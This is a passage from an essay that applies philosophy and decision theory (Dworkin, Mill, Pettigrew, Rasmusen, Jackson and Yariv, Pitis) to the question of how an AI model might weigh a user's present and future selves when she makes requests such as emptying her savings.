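Advance directives, which set out how doctors should treat someone who has lost the capacity to decide, are harder because the person may never recover. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed to enjoy her days. He asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as Margo's daily pleasures, from critical interests,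 which concern what makes her life as a whole a good one. Because Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, as she could when she signed, Dworkin thought that respecting her autonomy required following the directive.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed with Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that people often sign directives without knowing much about what dementia will be like for them, and that they can't revise their instructions once they have it. She also argued that not everyone cares about the overall shape of their life as much as Dworkin supposed. Dresser thought the law should protect the present patient, and that a contented patient like Margo has an interest in continuing to live.

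The unanimity test can't settle their dispute because its result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no treatment, giving Margo antibiotics for pneumonia makes her earlier self worse off, so the directive stands. If it is ordinary medical care, withholding them makes the present Margo worse off, so she gets the antibiotics. Dworkin and Dresser give reasons for preferring one self. Dresser's point about ignorance seems stronger, because Margo couldn't test her view of dementia before she signed. That point doesn't apply in the same way to a patient who signs a Ulysses contract after her fourth episode.

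### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Strotz wondered whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure. Mill opposed nearly all interference with people's choices about their own lives, but he thought most civilised countries were right to treat such a contract as void, because "it is not freedom to be allowed to alienate his freedom."

His argument starts from the reason we leave people alone. A person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable or at least bearable, and he will generally do best by pursuing his own good in his own way. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act. After that, his staying is no longer evidence that he wants to stay.

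Mill's reason could justify protecting the later self's preferences, or only his power to choose. Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a man sells himself to a kind master and is content for the rest of his life. His later self prefers this life to freedom, so a rule that protected his preferences would let the contract stand. Mill's reason still counts against the contract, because the man has given up his power to choose. In the second, the woman empties her account and at 60 bitterly wishes she hadn't. Her preferences are frustrated, but Mill's reason gives her no veto because she can still decide where to live, whether to work and whom to see.

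It protects the power to choose, though partly for the sake of the later self's welfare. Nobody can tell whether the slave is content or has given up, because he can't leave. The argument also doesn't require treating him as two people, since one person who wants to keep directing his own life has the same reason to object.

Mill thought that these reasons applied far beyond slavery, but that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. He doubted that any agreement should be irrevocable unless it concerned money or money's worth. Two people who have bound themselves to each other should be able to release each other, and someone who breaks a promise may still wrong those who planned their lives around it. On this view, the woman could bind herself quite firmly at 25 by putting her money into a pension that she can't open early. Alice's instruction is much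 weaker. Nobody else has planned their life around her diet, and the only person who could release her is an earlier self who can no longer be asked.

### Limits on the veto

A later self could have a veto over some choices but not others. The next table compares six limits on the veto across three requests, with inaction as the baseline. The first request is to empty the savings. The second is to book a large tattoo, which the woman will love for fifteen years and then mildly dislike. The third is to draw up a contract that would make her a slave for life in return for a payment to her family. No court would enforce the contract, but the request is a useful test because nearly everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't help with it.

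| Limit on the veto | Emptying the savings | Tattoo | Slavery contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Blocked if the pension would fall below a set minimum | Allowed | Blocked |
| Irreversible choices only | Blocked if she could not rebuild the savings | Blocked | Blocked |
| Loss of future choice only | Allowed, unless it would leave her destitute | Allowed | Blocked |
| Supermajority of selves | Blocked if too many selves would live on the smaller pension | Blocked, because most selves dislike it | Blocked, unless nearly all the selves come to accept it |
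| Expiry of the objection | Allowed after a delay | Allowed after a delay | Allowed after a delay |
| Voice without a veto | Warning, then help | Warning, then help | Warning, then help |

Under a harm threshold, a self can block an action only if it costs her more than some amount $h$:

$$U_t(b) - U_t(a) > h.$$

This fits the common view that mild regret about a tattoo is no reason to refuse one. But the scores have no fixed unit, so the assistant would need an outside measure, such as the minimum income in Viganò's proposal. It would then be applying its own standard of harm rather than the later self's. It would also have to add up repeated losses, or the woman could withdraw 1 percent of her savings a hundred times without ever crossing the threshold.

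A veto limited to irreversible choices still blocks the tattoo as firmly as the slavery contract. Refusing to help can also have irreversible effects. If the woman can't start her business at 30, she may find at 45 that her partner has moved on and the premises are gone. An assistant that counts only the irreversible effects of helping therefore favors refusal without saying so.

Requiring a supermajority instead of unanimity makes a veto much less likely. If each of the 50 selves accepts independently with a probability of 95 percent and 45 acceptances are enough, the action passes about 96 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. But up to five selves could lose everything, and those could be the last five years of the woman's life. Her present self, who wants the tattoo, has only one of the 50 votes. The result also depends on how long she lives. If she likes the tattoo for 15 years and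 mildly dislikes it for 35, it fails even a simple majority, although the dislike may amount to wearing long sleeves.

Letting an objection expire has very different results from letting a commitment expire. If the later self's objection lapses after thirty days, the woman gets what she asked for as long as she still wants it then. The delay prevents impulsive decisions, but the woman at 60 will miss her pension just as much if her younger self waited a month. Used alone, this rule would also require the assistant to draft the slavery contract after thirty days if the user still wanted it.

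Commitments could instead expire. Mill reports Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. Under that rule, the woman in the slavery contract could promise a few years of work and would regain her freedom at the end. Alice's instruction could likewise lapse after six months unless she renewed it, so it would still hold when she was hungry without binding her forever.

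Mill's limit, the loss of future choice, comes closest to what most people would say about all three requests. It is vague, since poverty also narrows a person's choices and an assistant would have to judge when they had become too narrow. But the assistant wouldn't need to know much about what the woman will want at 60, because she will almost certainly need some freedom and some money to pursue it. Mill's argument also doesn't depend on treating her present and future selves as separate parties, so this veto still holds if Korsgaard is right that a whole life has only one party.

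### A voice the user can override

For choices that leave the later self free, the assistant could argue the later self's case and then do what the user asks. Mill discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge only might collapse, he alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think. The savings withdrawal is like the second case, since the business may succeed.

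Mill's remarks on selling poison suggest what a good warning might include. He accepts a label on the bottle, because no buyer could object to knowing that it contains poison. He rejects requiring every buyer to get a doctor's certificate, because this would sometimes make poison impossible to obtain for legitimate uses and would always make it expensive. An assistant could similarly tell the woman what her pension would be after the withdrawal, without requiring approval from a model of her older self.

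Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose something like this for chatbots in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. They argue that companies train their models mainly to produce replies that people like at the time. This works for summaries and code, but someone who wants advice about her life may need to hear something unwelcome. They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but weeks of such answers can stop her from seeing her situation clearly, and a rating of any single reply won't reveal the problem.

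One proposal is for every provider to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. The user could ask for a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks them through with her, or a coach that challenges her. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement, citing the evidence or goals she had stated. She could then override the coach, change the goal or switch to another mode.

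In the savings example, a coach might remind the woman of the resolution she made at 25, show her the smaller pension and ask how she would manage if the business failed. If she still wanted the money, the coach would fill in the forms. It would have spoken for the woman at 60 without deciding for her. This would be too little protection in the case of the slavery contract, so giving the future self a voice works better alongside Mill's veto than as a replacement for it.

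Anderson and colleagues answer the objection that such a mode would be paternalistic by saying that users would choose it, could leave it and would see its reasons. They concede that defaults, labels and interface design could still steer people, and say that someone should audit those choices too. Their paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show that people would use the mode or benefit from it. They suggest following up with users days or weeks later to measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards their goals, but these measures would have the same limits as other delayed ratings.

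The arrangement also lets the present self decide whether the later self's interests are considered. The woman at 30 could turn the coach off before mentioning her savings. The override is a more direct problem for Alice, who wanted her instruction to hold just when she would want to cancel it. As a compromise, she could decide in advance how hard the instruction should be to undo, for example by requiring the assistant to wait an hour before ordering. If she was only hungry, she may have eaten something else by then. The wait would delay a real change of mind by only an hour.

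## Weighing and compensating selves instead of requiring agreement

After an hour's wait, Alice gets her takeaway no matter how much it may harm her later, while a veto would deny it to her even if she wanted it very badly. Neither rule takes into account how much one self gains compared with how much another loses. An assistant could do this by weighting each self's score and adding them up, or by asking whether the self who gains could compensate the self who loses.

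### Averaging the selves' utilities

Pettigrew calls his proposal the Aggregate Utility Solution. A person gives a weight to each of her past, present and future selves, and chooses the option with the highest weighted average of their utilities:

$$V(x) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(x), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

If her values never change, all her selves have the same utilities and averaging them makes no difference. The proposal therefore gives the same results as the standard theory for everyday choices, such as whether to take an umbrella.

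As long as every weight is positive, the average respects the Pareto principle, because an option that some selves prefer and none opposes always scores higher. But no single self can veto an option. Suppose the sizes of the gaps between scores in the savings table are meaningful, and let $w$ be the weight given to the woman at 30. Emptying the account then averages $2 + 8w$, withdrawing a quarter averages $6 + w$, and leaving the savings alone averages $5 - w$. Emptying the account has the highest average when $w$ is above 4/7, or about 0.57, although it leaves the woman at 60 worse off than doing nothing.

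Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to setting the weights, and treats the weight of past selves separately from the discounting of future ones. His discussion includes Parfit's defence of caring less about later selves. If the weights followed what Parfit calls connectedness, the woman at 30 might give herself two thirds of the weight and her older self one third, and she would empty the account. At 60 she would reverse the weights and wish she had withdrawn only a quarter of the money.

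Equal weights would avoid that reversal, but they can seem wrong for other reasons. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a pension scheme offers Erik a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the rides now but probably won't at ninety. Suppose Erik now rates accepting the offer 6 points above refusing it, and Erik at ninety rates it 4 points below. With equal weights he should accept, although only Erik at ninety will go on the trip. One could give more weight to the self who lives through the result, but then the woman at 30 should have more say about the business and the woman at 60 more say about the pension, which is impossible if each self has a single weight for all decisions.

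### Putting the selves on one scale

Weights also mean little unless the selves' utilities are measured on the same scale. Doubling all the scores of the woman at 30 would not change the preferences they represent, but it would affect the average in the same way as doubling her weight.

Pettigrew examines several ways of matching the scales. One is the Zero-One Rule, which sets each self's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. In the savings example, the woman's scores at 30 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and her scores at 60 become 0, 1 and 0.75. Under this rule, emptying the account ranks first only if the younger self has more than two thirds of the weight.

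This rule is flawed because an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the woman could also empty the account and borrow against her house. At 30 she likes this no better than leaving her savings alone, and at 60 she scores it at −14. On the new scale, the older self's scores for the original three options are 0.8, 1 and 0.95. They are close together because losing the house is so much worse than any of them.

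| Option | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw all the savings | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Withdraw a quarter | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Leave the savings alone | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Borrow against the house as well | – | 0 |

With equal weights, the assistant would now help her empty the account, although neither self has changed her mind about the original options.

A further problem is that when options create different selves, the result can depend on the scale each self uses. If the same selves count under every option, adding 4 points to all of one self's scores changes nothing, because every option gains equally. But Aneri becomes a police officer on one path and a conservation officer on the other. Suppose her present self scores the police path at 3 and the conservation path at 7, and has the same weight as her later self. With the earlier figures, the police path averages 5.5 and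 the conservation path 7. Adding 4 points to all the police officer's scores raises the police path's average to 7.5, putting it ahead. The same dependence on scale made it worthwhile for an AI maximising felt satisfaction to influence its user.

Rough comparisons may still be good enough for many choices. Rasmusen points out that people compare the gains and losses of friends and relatives all the time, and he doubts that economics ever managed without such comparisons. An assistant can tell without an exact scale that losing a pension matters more than missing a takeaway meal. The savings example is harder because both selves have a lot at stake.

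### When one self could repay another

The selves' gains and losses can be measured in money, even if their utilities have no common unit. Under the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change is an improvement if the winners could pay the losers enough to leave nobody worse off, whether or not they actually pay.

Rasmusen applies this criterion to a person with three selves, who receive equal incomes in successive periods. The middle self can smoke, which gives him pleasure worth 1 and does the last self harm worth α, where α is greater than 1. The person can save at interest rate $r$ but can't borrow. A payment of $P$ from the last self would be worth $P/(1+r)$ a period earlier. If the middle self gives the last self's gains a weight of $k$, he gains from a deal to stop smoking when

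$$\frac{P}{1+r} - 1 + k(\alpha - P) > 0.$$

The last self would pay at most α. At that price he has nothing left to gain, so the term with $k$ disappears and the deal is possible when

$$\alpha > 1 + r.$$

With an interest rate of 5 percent per period, a pleasure worth $100 would have to cause more than $105 of later harm to justify a ban. It doesn't matter how much the middle self cares about the last one. The criterion can therefore support a ban even for someone who always keeps to his plans. The first self's preferences would give no reason to interfere with such a person, because he already smokes only when his first self would want him to.

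The two selves can't actually make this deal, because the money would have to go back in time. The woman at 30 can leave money in an account for her older self, but her older self can send money back only if a lender advances it at 30 and the older self repays it. The lender has to trust her for decades, and the younger self, who signs for the loan, could spend the money and keep smoking.

Even free borrowing doesn't solve the problem in Rasmusen's model. The impatient first self would borrow against all three incomes and spend everything, leaving the last self with nothing to offer. For someone who discounts consistently, the criterion would then no longer support a smoking ban, although smoking would be just as harmful.

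Saving also makes it hard for one self to compensate another, because a self who is already putting money aside for later doesn't want any of it back. Rasmusen imagines a smoker who would quit if a stranger paid him $3,000, and whose future self would gladly pay $4,000 for him to do so. The smoker refuses the $3,000 from his future self because he would rather that self kept it. Rasmusen therefore recommends comparing what the winners would pay a third party to make the change with what the losers would pay to prevent it. This avoids the absurd refusal, but it also means the winner can no longer be said to buy the loser's consent.

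It is also unclear why a payment that nobody makes should justify a loss. Rasmusen gives the example of Smith, who has a dog but would prefer a cat, and Jones, who has a cat but would prefer a dog. Swapping pets would please them both, but if Smith gives Jones the dog and Jones keeps the cat, the animals fight and both men are worse off, so completing only half of a Pareto improvement can hurt everyone involved. Rasmusen also notes that his middle self never gains from the criterion, which counts against the defense that everybody gains in the long run if governments apply it to every policy. A stage of life that always loses has no reason to accept that bargain.

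In the savings example, compensation can only go from the younger self to the older one. If the assistant helps, the woman at 30 gains and can promise part of any profits to her pension. If it refuses, the woman at 60 gains but can't compensate her younger self. A plan that includes a payment to the older self is therefore more likely to leave both selves better off, though there will be no profits to share if the business fails.

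### The smoking licence

In *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare* (2004), Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla design a scheme in which earlier selves actually compensate later ones. They consider a smoker who knows she will smoke more later than she now wants to. When young, she might welcome a cigarette tax as a restraint on her later selves. Near the end of her life, she has little future left to protect, so the tax only costs her money. A tax alone therefore makes some of her selves better off at the expense of others.

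Under their proposal, she could buy a smoking licence while she is young:

1. The young smoker pays a fee for the licence.
2. In middle age she pays a tax on each pack, and receives a fixed sum equal to the tax the government expects to collect from her.
3. In the last period she receives a small additional payment.

The fixed sum stops the tax from making her poorer. The sum doesn't rise if she smokes more, so she still pays the tax on each extra pack and cuts down.

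Suppose that in middle age she would buy six packs at $4 each. The fifth is worth $5.50 to her and the sixth $4.50. A $1 tax makes her stop at five. She pays $5 in tax and gets $5 back, but she loses the 50 cents by which the sixth pack was worth more than its price. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla treat this loss as negligible, which is reasonable for a tiny tax. But if each earlier pack is worth $1 more than the next, a $2 tax makes her stop at four and lose $2, four times as much. The additional payment therefore has to cover this loss.

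Compensation is often possible. If her younger self would pay $2 to prevent the sixth pack, a $1 fee could fund a later payment of 75 cents and leave 25 cents for administration, ignoring interest. Every self would then be better off than without the licence, so the scheme passes the unanimity test on that baseline.

Enforcement is harder, because the middle-aged smoker would like to keep the fixed sum and avoid the tax. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla suggest that the government compare the tax she paid with the amount she agreed to, and fine her later for any shortfall. A smoker who wrongly expects to cut down easily would refuse the licence, even if she would later have been grateful for it. The child who misjudged his patience had the same problem with his parent's plan.

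Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla also sketch a version for saving, in which a person pays now for a future savings subsidy and accepts a matching fixed charge on her income tax. An assistant could try something similar with Alice by adding £3 to the price of each takeaway and paying her £12 a month, which equals the total surcharge on the four takeaways it expects her to order. Someone else would have to hold the money, because otherwise the hungry Alice could take it back.

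### When the average reverses itself

Many choices don't involve money that one self could pass to another, so an assistant may have to rely on weights. Even if everyone agrees on the scale and the weights, averaging has a drawback when the parties discount the future differently. A discount factor is how much someone values a benefit a year from now, compared with the same benefit today.

Suppose an assistant gives equal weight to two evaluators, perhaps models of the same user in a patient mood and an impatient one, with yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Each compares a benefit of 10 now with a benefit of 12 in a year. The patient evaluator prefers the 12, which is worth 10.8 to it today. The impatient one prefers the 10, because the 12 is worth only 6 to it today. Delaying both benefits by the same amount of time would not change either preference.

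Their average does change. If the 10 would arrive in $t$ years, the combined discount factor for the following year is

$$\frac{0.9^{t+1} + 0.5^{t+1}}{0.9^{t} + 0.5^{t}}.$$

| When the 10 arrives | Combined factor | Value of the 12 when the 10 arrives | Average prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.70 | 8.4 | 10 |
| In 2 years | 0.81 | 9.7 | 10 |
| In 3 years | 0.84 | 10.1 | 12 |
| In 5 years | 0.88 | 10.6 | 12 |

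The impatient evaluator gives a benefit in five years only 3 percent of its value, while the patient one gives it 59 percent, so the patient one almost decides the choice alone. The assistant plans to wait for the 12, but five years later it weights the two evaluators equally again and takes the 10. It behaves like the present-biased woman with the fruit tree, although neither evaluator is present-biased.

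Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if the parties have the same tastes within each period but different discount factors, any weighted sum that gives positive weight to at least two different factors is present-biased.

Using the average factor, 0.70, for every year would make the assistant consistent, but it could then reject a plan that both evaluators want. An example is a plan that brings a gain of 47 now, a loss of 140 in a year and a gain of 100 in two years.

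| Discount factor | Value of the plan today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47 − 70 + 25 = +2 |
| 0.9 | 47 − 126 + 81 = +2 |
| 0.7 | 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 |

The impatient evaluator likes the early gain and the patient one likes the late gain, but a factor of 0.7 doesn't give enough weight to either. Jackson and Yariv use this kind of plan to prove a broader result. If a smooth collective utility function respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent in their sense, it has to use the discount factor of one of the parties. If parties with the same factor also have the same tastes, the function follows one party's preferences. The conflict arises only with three or more dates, because with two, the average factor would satisfy both conditions.

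Voting doesn't avoid the difficulty either. In another of Jackson and Yariv's examples, three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. Relative to a steady plan A, plan B changes the benefits at three dates by +1, −6 and +6, and plan C changes them by +2, −6 and +3. Different majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, so the final choice could depend on the order in which the assistant compares the plans.

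People who choose for others show the same inconsistency. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, report that three quarters of the participants acting as planners were present-biased and fewer than 2 percent were time consistent. Recipients got tokens whose colours stood for dates, and each recipient's assigned discount factor reduced the value of tokens for later dates, so nobody had to wait for a reward. This design rules out the recipients' own inconsistency as an explanation, but it tests how planners combine payoffs, not how they would treat people who had to wait.

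Other economists have weakened the Pareto condition instead. Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka (2023), in *Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner*, describe a proposal by Feng and Ke that comes close to treating one user's selves as separate parties. It requires society to follow a preference only if all the successive selves of every individual share it. Society then has to be more patient than any individual. This makes sense because each new year brings another self for whom that year is the present, so later years lose less weight than they would if only today's selves counted. An assistant that followed this proposal could overrule a preference shared by all its user's present evaluators if one of her later selves disagreed.

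### Remembering the weights

The equal weights in the worked example cause no problem on the first day, but the plan reverses when the assistant restores them later. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency from time invariance, the requirement that preferences look the same from every date. An assistant can keep its plans if it gives up time invariance and lets its weights depend on what has already happened.

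Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how to weigh and compensate selves instead of requiring them to agree. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In his example, an agent chooses each day whether to work or play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

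| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that when parties' discount factors differ, no Markovian combination of their preferences can in general satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, dynamic consistency, and a weak condition called Pareto indifference, which requires the aggregate to be indifferent whenever every party is. The proof also assumes that every party has some influence, which rules out a dictator. Pareto indifference alone would allow negative weights, so a designer who wants the aggregate to follow unanimous preferences has to require positive ones.

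His remedy is to multiply each party's weight by its own discount factor after every step. If $\gamma_i$ is party $i$'s factor and $\gamma_\Sigma$ is the factor of the aggregate, the new weight is

$$w_i' = w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma_\Sigma$ changes all the weights by the same proportion, so we can leave it out for now. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Another day of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned. These weights change with time, whereas the weights in Critch's machine change with how well each party predicts.

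In the worked example, the patient evaluator would have about 95 percent of the weight after five years and the impatient one about 5 percent. The combined discount factor for the following year would still be 0.88, so the assistant would wait for the 12. Besides the original weights and discount factors, it would need only one number for each evaluator, not a full record of those years. But it would have to keep those numbers through every new conversation and every replacement of the underlying model. If the user cleared the assistant's memory, the impatient evaluator would get its half of the weight back and the assistant would take the 10.

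The next table compares the methods, assuming that all weights are positive and each party is consistent on its own.

| Method | Follows a preference that every party shares | Can leave a party below the baseline | Consistent over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, original weights restored each time | Yes | Yes | Only if discount factors are equal |
| Weighted sum with remembered weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
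| One average discount factor | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| One party decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compensation that nobody pays | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Compensation that someone pays | Yes | No | Only if the deal binds later selves |

Remembered weights achieve consistency by letting the first day's preferences govern all later ones. The impatient evaluator may accept this at the start, because it hardly cares about year five. By year five, the evaluator cares about that year as much as it once cared about the first, but it has almost no weight left. Pitis recognises the problem and argues that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

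He therefore suggests "historical discounting", which mixes the remembered weights with fresh ones at each step. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the memory to keep. In his example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. With η = 0.95, it plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.163, compared with 3.200 for full commitment and 2.635 with no memory of earlier weights. For a user whose values may change, that small loss seems reasonable. But somebody still has to choose η, and the woman at 30 and the woman at 60 may well disagree about it.
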